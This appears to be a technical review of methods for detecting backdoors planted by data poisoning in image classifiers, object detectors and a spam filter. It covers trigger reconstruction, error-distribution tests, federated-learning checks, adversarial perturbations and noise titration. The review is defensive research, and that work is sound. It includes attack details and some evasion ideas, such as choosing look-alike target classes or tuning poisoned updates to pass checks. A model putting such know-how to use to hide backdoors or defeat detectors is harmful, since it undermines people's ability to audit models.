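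If the trigger search had the same error rates as the first test and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the 59 flagged models to about 11 or 12, of which nine would be backdoored. But it is doubtful that the mistakes are independent. Xiang and colleagues point out that some class pairs in clean models also need only a small change, and a label that is easy to reach may attract ordinary errors for the same reason. A model may also be backdoored even if the search finds no trigger. On the traffic-sign network, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, the target label's index fell below 2 once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14.

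If the search finds a candidate trigger, the tester can try it on new images and use it to repair the network. *Neural Cleanse* adds the reconstructed trigger to some clean training images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network on them for one pass through the data. This reduced the success rate of the original triggers from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six networks. The same repair lowered accuracy by less than 1% when applied to labels that the detector had flagged by mistake, so acting on a false alarm may do little harm.

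## Ordinary errors on clean inputs

Poisoning usually makes the target label more common in the training data, and a classifier tends to predict common labels when its confidence is low. This is one reason to expect a backdoor to change a model's predictions on clean images.

### The target label's share of the training data

Suppose a training set has K equally common classes. The attacker picks a random share p of the images, adds the trigger to them and relabels them all as the target class. The other images keep their correct labels, which gives each class (1 − p)/K of the training set. The target label also gets the relabelled images, so its share is

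(1 − p)/K + p

With ten classes and a poisoning rate of 10%, the target label has 19% of the training examples and every other label has 9%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the figures are 10.9% and 9.9%.

The target label is therefore 1 + pK/(1 − p) times as common as any other label. This ratio grows with the number of classes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it is 1.1 with ten classes, 3.0 with 200, and about 27 with the 2,622 classes, one per person, in Liu and colleagues' face network.

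Under Bayes' rule, making a label twice as common doubles its odds against the others. Suppose a clean network gives a clean photograph 0.5 for the correct label and 0.3 for the target label. With ten classes and 10% poisoning, the target label is 2.1 times as common as each other label, so its 0.3 would count as about 0.63 and the prediction would switch to it. With 1% poisoning, the 0.3 would count as 0.33 and the prediction would stay correct. In general, the prediction would switch if the target's value was at least 47% of the leading value at 10% poisoning, or at least 91% at 1% poisoning. The affected photographs are those for which the network's prediction was already uncertain, and it tends to misclassify those more often.

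This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it has a serious weakness. All the extra examples of the target label carry the trigger, so among the training images without a trigger, the target label is exactly as common as any other. A network that recognises the trigger perfectly can learn to associate the whole surplus with the trigger and classify clean images just as a clean network would. Predictions on clean images will shift only if the trigger's effect spreads to them, for instance because the network recognises the trigger partly by features that ordinary images also have.

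### How a backdoor could leak

A network's last layer scores each label by taking a weighted sum of the image's features and adding a constant called the bias. The bias is the same for every image, so if training raises the target label's bias, that label's score rises on clean images too.

Yu and colleagues derive how a triggered training image affects this bias. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the bias is s − 1, where s is the softmax value the network gives the target label. The gradient is negative when s is below 1, so each such image pushes the bias up. Images with other labels push it down, each by its softmax value for the target label. These effects balance when the average softmax value for the target label, over the whole training set, equals that label's share of the training set.

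With ten classes and 10% poisoning, the average value for the target label across clean and triggered images must be 19%. If the triggered images average 100%, the clean images need to average only 10%, the same as in a clean network. If the triggered images average 95%, the clean images must average about 10.6%. That increase of 0.56 points would add 56 predictions of the target label per 10,000 clean images if all of it turned into such predictions. With 1% poisoning and triggered images still averaging 95%, the increase would add only five.

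This calculation is rough, because it applies to training images and assumes that training continues until the bias stops changing. Still, it suggests that a more reliable backdoor may have less effect on ordinary errors.

Yu and colleagues examined the last layers of several CIFAR-10 networks and found that the weights for the target label were clearly larger than those for other labels. In a network whose trigger was blended into the whole image, the target label's weights were not unusually large on average, but its bias was the largest. A larger bias does not prove that the network favours the target label on clean images, because training can offset it with lower weights. Yu and colleagues describe such joint changes, which keep the attack effective without harming performance on clean images.

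Clean-label attacks do not change the label frequencies. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) defines them as attacks in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. The class-frequency argument therefore gives no reason to expect more errors on the target label, and there may even be fewer. If the attacker puts the trigger on half of the target class in a ten-class data set, the target label has only 5.3% of the untriggered images, while each other label has 10.5%. A network that classifies the triggered images by their trigger might then choose the target label less often when it is unsure.

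Uneven training data also makes a backdoor's target label harder to identify. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) concludes that counting the labels in the training set is an ineffective way to find the target label. In the data for its experiments, some labels were already much more common than others before any poisoning. A defender who has only the finished model sees the label frequencies indirectly, through the model's predictions, and has even less chance of telling a surplus caused by poisoning from a natural one.

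### How many extra errors there are

Gu and colleagues trained a separate backdoored network on MNIST for each of the 90 ways to pair a source digit with a different target digit. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. The backdoored networks' error rates on clean images differed from the clean network's by between −0.05 and +0.17 percentage points. The clean network made about 50 errors on the 10,000 test images, and the backdoored networks made between five fewer and 17 more.

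Seventeen extra errors could change the error distribution considerably. Suppose the clean network's 50 errors were spread evenly, with five on each label. If all 17 extra errors went to the target label, it would have 22 of 67 errors, or 33%. If the extra errors were also spread evenly, its share would stay at 10%. A tester who expects an even spread and accepts a 5% chance of flagging a clean model would need to see at least 15 of the 67 errors on one label. The target label would therefore need at least ten of the 17 extra errors to be flagged.

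This is the most favourable of the 90 cases. In the others the backdoor added at most 17 errors, and in some it added none. However, the target label could also gain errors that previously went to other labels, without changing the total. Gu and colleagues do not report which labels the misclassified inputs received, so we cannot tell whether this happened. They also compared all 90 networks with a single clean one, and some of the differences may be no larger than those between two clean networks trained from different starting weights.

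They did find that clean errors became more common as the proportion of triggered images in the training data rose. More leakage would have this effect, but so might a harder training task. In one of their road-sign experiments, the attack gave each triggered sign a random wrong label. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, a larger loss than the yellow square caused when it had a fixed target label. Because the random-label attack had no target label, a loss of accuracy does not by itself indicate that errors lean towards one.

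In experiments from 2023, Abad and colleagues compared clean image classifiers with backdoored ones at poisoning rates of up to 2%. Accuracy on clean images almost always fell by less than a percentage point, and fell further as the poisoning rate rose. The largest loss, about two points, occurred in a ResNet trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.96%.

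With so many classes, even a small leak could be visible. At about 82% accuracy, the network would make roughly 1,800 errors on 10,000 images, or nine per label if they were spread evenly. The two-point loss accounts for 200 of them. If a tenth of those 200 went to the target label, it would have about 29 errors, and 22 would be enough to stand out against an even spread. A real clean network would not spread its errors evenly, but the calculation suggests that a test of ordinary errors is most likely to work with many labels and moderate accuracy, both of which the face network of Liu and colleagues had.

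### Error counts by label

A direct test of the 2018 idea would be to train many clean and backdoored classifiers, run them all on clean test images and compare how often each label appears among the errors. No published study appears to have done this. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, 2024) lists checks on the distribution of predictions as a type of defence and calls the idea feasible. But Jin bases this on a model being more likely to give the target label when the inputs carry the trigger, which doesn't help a defender who has only clean inputs.

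*Adversarial examples are useful too!* (Borji, 2020) reports a small experiment with four backdoors in digit classifiers, each of which made the classifier mistake one digit for another, such as 8 for 9. Borji added a patch to 2,000 images of the source digit, changed their labels and retrained the network on them. He found that the backdoored networks' confusion matrices on clean test images resembled the clean network's.

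This is evidence against a very strong concentration of errors, but a visual comparison could easily miss a moderate one. A digit classifier labels about a thousand images of each digit correctly, and an increase from five to fifteen images wrongly labeled 9 would be hard to see next to those numbers. Borji gives no error totals by label, and his detection method uses adversarial examples instead.

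Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, trained a network to separate spam from legitimate email, or "ham". They used two triggers, a short comic verse and a quotation attributed to Pascal. They added one of the triggers to a tenth of the spam in the training data and labelled those emails "ham", the target label. At least 99% of triggered spam received that label. The table shows the number of errors on about 760 clean test emails, averaged over five training runs.

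| Trigger | Network | Spam labelled ham | Ham labelled spam | Share of errors labelled ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Clean | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Verse | Backdoored | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| Quotation | Clean | about 14 | 7 | about 67% |
| Quotation | Backdoored | 8 | 8 | 50% |

(The figure of 14 follows from the clean network's accuracy of 97.18%.)

The target label's share of the errors rises with the verse, as expected from the 2018 idea, but falls with the quotation. The two clean results also differ by about 20 points, although neither network has a backdoor. If the verse figures were counts from single runs, a rise at least as large as the verse's would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The experiment therefore gives the idea no real support, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. Ham already made up about 79% of the training emails, and relabelling a tenth of the spam raised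 that only to about 81%. Any effect should therefore be small, and 15 to 21 errors are too few to detect it.

Comparing particular pairs of classes might be more sensitive. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measures how often a network trained only on correct labels gives the target label to triggered images of one class. The rate was 0.1% for trucks with the target label "deer", but 6.1% for dogs with the target label "cat", because the network already confuses cats and dogs.

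If a backdoor caused a classifier to mislabel 20 more clean images out of 1,000, a rise from one truck labelled "deer" to 21 would be unmistakable, but a rise from 61 dogs labelled "cat" to 81 could well be chance. An attacker could try to avoid this kind of test by choosing a target class that the source class already resembles.

Yu and colleagues trained more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, using four data sets and twelve network architectures, to evaluate their detector. Running such a collection on clean test images, along with clean networks trained in the same way, would produce the missing error distributions with little new work.

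### Comparing successive versions of a model

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model on data they keep private. In each round, some clients send changes to a central server, which combines the changes into a new version of the model. A malicious client can send a change that plants a backdoor. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses the errors of earlier versions as the reference for judging each new one.

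Each client that checks a new version runs it on its own labelled images. For every class y, the client calculates the share of all its images that belong to y but get a wrong label, and the share that wrongly get the label y. An error distribution would use the same column total as the second share, the number of images wrongly labelled y, but divide it by the number of errors instead of the number of all images. The client then subtracts the new version's figures from the previous version's, which gives two differences per class, or 20 for CIFAR-10.

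The client then compares these 20 differences, taken together, with the differences between versions that the server accepted earlier. It uses the local outlier factor, a statistic that measures how isolated a point is compared with its nearest neighbours. If the new differences are more isolated than usual, the client votes against the version. The server rejects the version if enough clients vote against it.

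Andreina and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that was already more than 90% accurate. The backdoor made it label cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the clients that checked the model had such pictures. Ten clients and the server voted on each version, five votes were enough to reject it, and the comparison covered the last 20 changes. The system caught every poisoned version and wrongly rejected between 2.9% and 4.3% of the clean ones, depending on how the data were divided. When the server checked alone, it wrongly rejected between 11% and 19%. The perfect detection rate is uncertain because each of the five runs contained only three poisoned versions.

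They also tried an attacker who knew about the check and adjusted the change until it passed on the attacker's own images. The clients and server together still caught every attempt in the reported comparison, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three ways of dividing the data. The attacker could control the errors on its own images but could not control them on other clients' images.

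These results are good evidence that planting a backdoor can change a classifier's errors on inputs without the trigger, but much weaker evidence that the errors go to the target label. The check reacts to any unusual change, including a fall in errors or more mistakes on the source class. Andreina and colleagues illustrate such a change by plotting the error rate for class 7 of CIFAR-10, which is horses in the standard numbering, although their attack concerns cars and birds.

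In a second experiment, on handwritten characters, the attack mislabelled an entire class. The system caught all of these attacks without a false alarm when it compared the last 20 changes, but missed all of them when it compared only the last 10. This is weak evidence that the system can detect hidden backdoors, because the attack needed no trigger and any ordinary test set would reveal the mislabelled class.

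The method also depends on a history of mostly clean versions, which someone who buys a single finished model doesn't have. Even with a history, a sudden change in the errors could have causes other than a backdoor. Andreina and colleagues note that honest changes early in training can shift the error rates enough to cause false alarms.

### Low-confidence predictions in object detectors

The best evidence that a backdoor can bias a model towards the target label on clean inputs comes from object detectors, which find the objects in a picture and label each one. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a label and a confidence value, and then removes duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. DistScan, a method by Wang and colleagues, counts the labels of the proposed boxes before this step. It includes both correct and incorrect labels, so it does not measure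 errors.

DistScan runs the detector on a set of clean pictures and discards boxes with a confidence below 0.0005. It computes each label's share of the remaining boxes, then measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these shares and each class's share of the labelled objects in the training data. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, DistScan flags the detector as backdoored. The reasoning is that the label shares of a clean detector's boxes reflect how common each class was in training, and that a backdoor distorts those shares.

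Wang and colleagues tested 288 object detectors, of which 72 were clean. They used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors and the data sets PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes, and MS-COCO, with 80. One attack made the detector give objects a chosen target label, one made it miss objects, and one made it report objects that weren't there. For each combination of attack, detector type and data set, they compared 18 backdoored detectors with 18 clean ones. Their method distinguished the two groups with an average accuracy of 96.99%, and its lowest AUC for any combination was 0.91.

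They then tested another 360 detectors on PASCAL VOC, with three other attacks and two more detector types. The mean AUC was 0.87, higher than the 0.73 and 0.58 of two competing methods but lower than in most of the original combinations.

The direction of the change matters most for the 2018 idea. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with a target label made that label more common among the proposals on clean pictures. Attacks that made objects of a chosen class disappear made proposals with that label rarer, and attacks without a target shifted many classes at once. A defender who looked only for a label with too many predictions could miss some of these backdoors.

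#### The effect of discarding uncertain proposals

DistScan includes proposals in which the detector has almost no confidence. The table shows how its accuracy changes with the minimum confidence, averaged over the three original attacks.

| Minimum confidence | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.0005 | 100% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
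| 0.001 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 97.2% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| 0.05 | 90.7% | 95.4% | 71.3% | 78.7% |

Without a minimum, DistScan does no better than guessing on Faster R-CNN, because this detector proposes the same number of boxes for every class before filtering, which makes all the distributions uniform.

As the minimum rises above 0.0005, accuracy falls in three of the four columns. Accuracy for the attack with a target label, on YOLOv5 and PASCAL VOC, drops from 100% to 78% when the minimum is 0.01. Wang and colleagues explain that a strict filter removes genuine proposals along with the noise. The results also suggest that much of the lean is in proposals too weak to affect the detector's final output. If so, an error distribution would miss much of the signal, because it counts only the label with the highest score.

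YOLOv5 on MS-COCO is an exception, since its accuracy hardly changes at any setting. Even a minimum confidence of 0.05 is far below what one would expect of a final label, so the table doesn't show how well DistScan would work on final predictions.

#### Choice of pictures and thresholds

The result also depends on the choice of clean pictures. For YOLOv5, Wang and colleagues used whole photographs chosen at random. For Faster R-CNN, they used the data set's labelled boxes to cut out single objects, ten from each class, and resized them to the same size. Average accuracy fell from 96.3% to 67.6% when they used whole photographs with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. Accuracy against the attack with a target label fell from 100% to 72% when they used cut-out objects with YOLOv5 on the same data set.

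They attribute this to how the detectors learn. YOLOv5 learns to classify objects in whole images, while the classifier in Faster R-CNN receives only the regions that an earlier stage has selected. The explanation is plausible, but they chose whole random photographs for YOLOv5 partly because these did slightly better on the models under test. A defender with a new type of detector would have to choose pictures without knowing which kind works.

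The accuracy figures have a similar problem, because Wang and colleagues set each threshold to maximize accuracy on the models they were evaluating. With 18 clean and 18 backdoored models, an uninformative score would reach about 59% accuracy on average with a threshold chosen this way. They also seem to have used a different threshold for each attack, since on MS-COCO one of the 18 clean YOLOv5 models causes a false alarm in the test with disappearing objects but none does in the other two tests. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so they couldn't tune the threshold like this. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it better measures how well the score separates clean models from backdoored ones.

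The selection of models probably helped as well, because Wang and colleagues kept only backdoored detectors that still worked well on clean pictures and failed almost completely on triggered ones. Weaker backdoors might produce smaller shifts.

#### Applying the method to classifiers

A classifier's softmax values contain information similar to that in a detector's weak proposals. A defender who can see these values could average them for each label over many clean images instead of counting only the top label. In the earlier calculation, a leak raised the average softmax value for the target label, which could happen without changing any prediction. Averaging would also use every image, while an accurate classifier makes only a few errors to count.

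The lean toward frequent classes may be weaker in classifiers. Many of a detector's proposals cover background or parts of objects, which give little evidence for any label, so the frequency of each class in training can have a large influence. Test images for a classifier usually show one clear object. Wang and colleagues tested only object detectors, so their results do not show that the lean also occurs in classifiers.

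## Errors provoked by adversarial perturbations

If a classifier makes too few errors on clean images, a tester can alter each image slightly until the classifier mislabels it, then count how many altered images receive each label. Testers usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes a separate adversarial perturbation for each image.

### How projected gradient descent works

PGD normally measures how wrong the network is about an image using the loss that training minimises, L = −ln s(y), where s(y) is the softmax value for the correct label y. In the first road-sign example, "stop" had a value of 0.66, so the loss for a stop sign is 0.42. If the value fell to 0.30, the loss would rise to 1.20. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, while PGD keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image.

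The tester first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss. They then move each pixel by a small fixed amount, α, in the direction that raises it. Finally, they clip the result so that no pixel is further than a limit, ε, from its original value or outside the valid range. They repeat this several times:

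x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and ε is often set to 8, so a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If α is 2 and brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, its value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there because clipping undoes any further increase. Another version of PGD limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

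The perturbation is untargeted, which means that the tester pushes the image away from its correct label without choosing a wrong one. (If the tester chose the label, the counts would mostly reflect that choice.) The gradient shows what determines the wrong label. If z(j) is the network's score for label j, then

∇L = Σ s(j) · (∇z(j) − ∇z(y))

where the sum runs over all the wrong labels. A label has a strong influence if its softmax value is already high, or if small changes to the pixels can raise its score quickly compared with the correct label's. A backdoor could therefore attract perturbed images in two ways. It could leak into clean images and raise the target label's softmax value, or it could make the target label's score unusually sensitive to certain pixel patterns. Sensitivity of this kind need not affect undisturbed images at all, so provoked errors could reveal a backdoor that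 ordinary errors do not.

PGD also causes many errors. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 94.01% on clean images and 0.01% under PGD. On 10,000 images, that is 599 errors without PGD and 9,999 with it. On traffic signs, accuracy fell from 99.36% to 11.80%. Networks trained to resist perturbations make fewer errors, but one such CIFAR-10 network still mislabelled about 23% of the perturbed images.

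A defender with only 100 clean CIFAR-10 images would get about 100 errors by perturbing them with projected gradient descent (PGD), instead of about six without it. With 100 errors and ten labels, a label needs at least 19 errors to stand out against an even spread. A label that attracts 40% of errors on average would almost always reach that threshold. However, computing the gradients requires the network's weights, so a defender who can only submit images and see predictions cannot use PGD in this form.

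### The finding on ten-class models

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) counted the labels that clean and backdoored networks gave to perturbed images. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. For each of the ten labels, they planted a backdoor with that label as the target and perturbed 10,000 images.

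The clean network spread the perturbed images almost evenly over the wrong labels, about 11% each. Each backdoored network assigned more than 40% of them to its target label. The most frequent label changed with the attacker's choice of target, so the concentration can't be explained by a natural tendency of perturbed images to receive one particular label in every network.

A 40% share is nearly four times the even share but not a majority, so the original test by Liu and colleagues could miss it.

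Mu and colleagues also found that the most frequent label matched the target label for two other backdoor attacks: Blended, which mixes a picture into the whole image, and SIG, which adds a sinusoidal signal. They found the same match on traffic signs with 43 classes. Niu and colleagues extended the result to larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They also report that it holds for both ways of limiting the perturbation and for the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

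The match also appeared when each class's target was the next class, as in the digit attack by Gu and colleagues. The errors could then be spread almost evenly across the labels, so a tester would have to look at each true class separately to see the pattern.

These results are strong evidence that provoked errors can reveal a backdoor in a ten-class convolutional network. They are less informative about how well a defender would do with an unknown backdoor, because Mu and colleagues chose different perturbation settings for each attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack to prepare for.

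### Whether perturbations imitate the trigger

Mu and colleagues suggest that the trigger and the perturbation activate the same neurons. Training on poisoned images creates neurons that respond to the trigger and raise the target label's score. Activating these neurons may be the easiest way for PGD to increase the loss.

They support this explanation by comparing features, the values a network computes just before its final layer. For WaNet, the average distance between the features of triggered and perturbed images was 48.13 when they computed the perturbations on a clean network, but 15.85 when they computed them on the backdoored one. For SIG, the distance fell from 135.91 to 78.18. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the final layer assigns labels directly from these features, so images that receive the same label will tend to have similar features, whatever the cause.

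Mu and colleagues also prove a result for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern P, which the attacker adds to ℓ training images. The share of the perturbation's length that points along P is at least

0.414a / √((0.414a)² + (a + b)²)

Here a = ℓ|P|² and b = √2·K/(e^τ + K), where K is the number of classes and τ is the margin by which the classifier separates clean images. The constant 0.414 is √2 − 1.

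They conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. However, the bound cannot exceed 0.38, even if b is zero, so the two could be as much as 67.5 degrees apart. That is still far more alignment than chance would produce, since two random directions in a 32-by-32 colour image typically have an overlap of only about 0.02. But the theorem doesn't show that the perturbation reproduces the trigger, and it doesn't cover deep networks or triggers that warp the image.

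Their repair method indirectly supports the idea that perturbed images activate the same neurons as the trigger. If so, training the network to label perturbed images correctly should weaken the backdoor. They perturbed a small set of clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the backdoored network on them, then trained it further on the unperturbed images. This reduced WaNet's attack success rate from 99.50% to 0.46%, while training on clean images alone reduced it only to 12.80%. However, the method also worked well against BadNets, whose trigger is a visible patch, and later measurements on a different type of network suggest that perturbations seldom imitate such patches.

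### Measurements on vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) reported these later measurements in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and passes information between them, whereas a convolutional network applies small filters across the whole image. The researchers used backdoored models from the BackdoorBench collection and perturbed clean images with five steps of PGD and an ε of 8. The target was always label 0.

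The table gives the share of 3,200 perturbed images that received the target label. The three figures in each cell are for poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over wrong labels | | 11.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| BadNets | Visible patch | 14.2 / 14.8 / 19.6% | 0.6 / 5.5 / 7.6% | not tested |
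| TrojanNN (Liu and colleagues) | Patch designed to activate chosen neurons | 18.3 / 19.9 / 17.8% | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.7% | 4.2 / 2.9 / 3.1% |
| Blended | Picture mixed into the whole image | 21.0 / 18.3 / 19.5% | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2% | not tested |
| Input-Aware | Pattern that varies with the image | not tested | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.0% | not tested |
| SSBA | Faint pattern that varies with the image | 16.8 / 17.0 / 15.9% | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.1% | 3.9 / 3.8 / 69.5% |
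| WaNet | Slight warping | 11.4 / 34.7 / 37.6% | 1.9 / 1.9 / 4.0% | 4.7 / 8.0 / 4.6% |
| BPP | Fewer colour levels | 32.2 / 59.3 / 20.5% | 28.9 / 31.2 / 41.5% | not tested |

On CIFAR-100, the target label received less than an even share of the perturbed images in 13 of the 21 models. In the Blended models, it received seven of 3,200 images, compared with about 32 under an even spread. The backdoor still worked, since the Blended model with a 5% poisoning rate gave the target label to 99.5% of triggered images. The target label also received less than an even share in the TrojanNN model with the same poisoning rate, which had an attack success rate of 99.7%.

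#### Above chance but not the most frequent label

In the CIFAR-100 model with WaNet and 10% poisoning, the target label received 128 perturbed images, four times its share under an even split and more than chance can plausibly explain. But Karayalçin and colleagues found that other labels received similar shares in the WaNet and BadNets models, so a tester who picked the label with the most errors could easily pick the wrong one. On CIFAR-100, only BPP gave the target label an obviously large share.

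A comparison with clean models might reveal a backdoor that this ranking misses. Karayalçin and colleagues examined only backdoored models, but those that showed little sign of favoring one label can serve as a rough substitute for clean ones. On CIFAR-100, models backdoored with the four attacks other than BadNets, WaNet and BPP never assigned label 0 to more than 0.8% of the perturbed images. If clean models behave similarly, the 7.6% for BadNets and the 4.0% for WaNet are large increases, even though label 0 doesn't dominate in either case.

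On CIFAR-10, the evidence from a similar comparison looks weaker. The target label received more than an even share in all 18 models, although for WaNet at 1% poisoning the difference could be chance. But for Blended, SSBA and TrojanNN, the share was no larger at 10% poisoning than at 1%. This would be expected if label 0 ("airplane" in the standard numbering) attracted nearly a fifth of the perturbed images even without a backdoor. Every model had the same target label, so these measurements cannot separate that tendency from the effect of a backdoor.

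The smaller shares would also be harder for a defender to detect. If a label's underlying share were 18%, it would receive the threshold of 19 errors out of 100 less than half the time. Only one of the 18 CIFAR-10 models, BPP at 5% poisoning, had a target share above the 40% that Mu and colleagues reported.

#### What happens inside the network

Karayalçin and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations use the backdoor. For each layer of the network, they measured the average change in activity caused by adding the trigger, which gives a "backdoor direction". They then calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and the change caused by each perturbation. The similarity is 1 if both point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

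On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, the results halfway through the network (layer 6) were as follows.

| Attack | Perturbed images that got the target label | Other perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| BPP | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| WaNet | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| BadNets | 0.05 | 0.06 |

For BPP and WaNet, the perturbations that led to the target label affected the network in much the same way as the trigger. This similarity appears well before the final layer, so it is better evidence for Mu and colleagues' explanation than their own feature comparison. For BadNets, the perturbed images became more similar to triggered ones only near the final layer, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute mostly to the shared target label.

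The same measurements support the idea that perturbed images are misclassified as "airplane" for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. For BadNets, Blended, SSBA and TrojanNN on CIFAR-10, at 10% poisoning, the similarity in layer 8 was nearly the same whether or not the perturbed image received the target label, and differences appeared only in later layers.

### Why the results differ

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the target label is the most frequent mainly in data sets with few classes. With more classes, PGD can reach more wrong labels, and some may be very close to the correct one. The guarantee in the theorem by Mu and colleagues also weakens as the number of classes grows. If a is 1 and τ is 5, the lower bound falls from 0.36 with ten classes to 0.26 with a hundred.

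But the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation. WaNet's target share on CIFAR-100 was far smaller than on CIFAR-10, but at 10% poisoning it was between three and four times the even share on both. At the same poisoning rate, BPP's share was twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. The highest share, 69.5%, came from Tiny-ImageNet, which has the most classes.

The effect of architecture is hard to assess because the studies also used different perturbation settings. The only directly comparable case with published shares is WaNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, where the target label's share was more than 40% on the convolutional network and 37.6% on the vision transformer. That gap is too small to suggest that vision transformers behave very differently. A proper comparison would train both architectures on the same poisoned data and perturb the same images with the same settings.

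A more specific explanation is how visible the trigger is. With an ε of 8, PGD cannot turn a dark area into a white square, but it may be able to imitate a slight warping or a small change in colour. This explanation fits the internal measurements for WaNet, BPP and BadNets, but it fits the error counts less well. On CIFAR-100, BadNets had a larger target share than WaNet at both 5% and 10% poisoning, and SSBA's faint trigger produced almost no errors on the target label.

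The counts can be very unstable. For SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, the target label received 3.8% of the perturbed images at 5% poisoning and 69.5% at 10%, although the attack success rates were almost the same (98.9% and 99.3%). The target label's share also varied widely for BPP on CIFAR-10, where it was highest at the middle poisoning rate. With only one model for each combination of attack, data set and poisoning rate, it is impossible to tell how much of this variation comes from the poisoning rate and how much from random differences in training.

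How the attacker plants the backdoor may also matter. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) found no bias towards particular wrong labels in backdoors planted without data poisoning.

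## Errors provoked by noise and by disturbing the network

Projected gradient descent requires the network's weights, but a tester who can only submit images and read softmax values can still use random noise. Noise also pushes an image in a random direction, so the noisy image's label depends on the network rather than on a search for the nearest mistake.

### Random noise on the input

In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) add a random number to every pixel, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They raise σ step by step.

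Erichson and colleagues first demonstrated the effect on two four-class networks, one clean and one backdoored. The trigger was a 3-by-3 square in the lower right corner, and class 0 was the target label. They took one image from each of the other three classes and tracked its average scores as σ rose from 0 to 10. In the clean network the scores hardly changed. In the backdoored network the scores for all three images shifted towards the target class, which they describe as a "sink".

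The drift needs strong noise. Under weak noise, the score of label k changes by approximately

Δz(k) ≈ σ · Σ g(i) · η(i)

where g(i) is the gradient of the score with respect to pixel i, and η(i) is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation one. The positive and negative values of η(i) cancel on average, so the expected change is zero for every label. Erichson and colleagues conclude that the drift comes from the network's response to large disturbances, for which the approximation fails. However, a zero average doesn't settle which label wins. If one label's gradients are large, its score swings further both up and down, and it may overtake the correct label more often even under weak noise.

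#### The titration score

Their detector does not count labels. For each noise level it computes a "titration score", named after the chemical procedure of adding a solution bit by bit until a reaction occurs:

T = (noisy images whose largest softmax value exceeds γ) / (all noisy images)

If γ is 0.95 and the network's largest output value is above 0.95 for 189 of 1,000 noisy images, the score is 18.9%. The score measures the network's confidence, not which label it chooses. A network that spread noisy images evenly over ten labels with 99% confidence would score 100%, while one that gave them all the target label with 90% confidence would score zero. Erichson and colleagues chose the measure because they observed backdoored models giving noisy images the target label with high confidence, and did not observe this in clean models.

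The table shows the scores for a γ of 0.95. The ranges cover backdoors with different target labels and trigger strengths.

| Data set and network | Noise level σ | Clean | Backdoored, square patch | Backdoored, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% | 100% |
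| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% | not reported |

The lowest MNIST score, 65.9%, belongs to the faintest trigger, but the strongest trigger has the next lowest, 72.5%. In PyramidNet, the backdoor with label 3 as its target scored 43.6% and those with labels 28 and 53 scored 99.9%, although all three attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time. The score therefore depends on more than how well the backdoor works. (One pair of figures can't be right for a single set of noisy images. In a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, 97.1% of them exceed a confidence of 0.95 and 99.1% exceed 0.99.)

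The test takes less than two seconds and needs no data. Erichson and colleagues obtained nearly the same scores with pure noise as with noisy photographs, so the underlying picture evidently makes little difference at these noise levels. The table uses the pure-noise scores.

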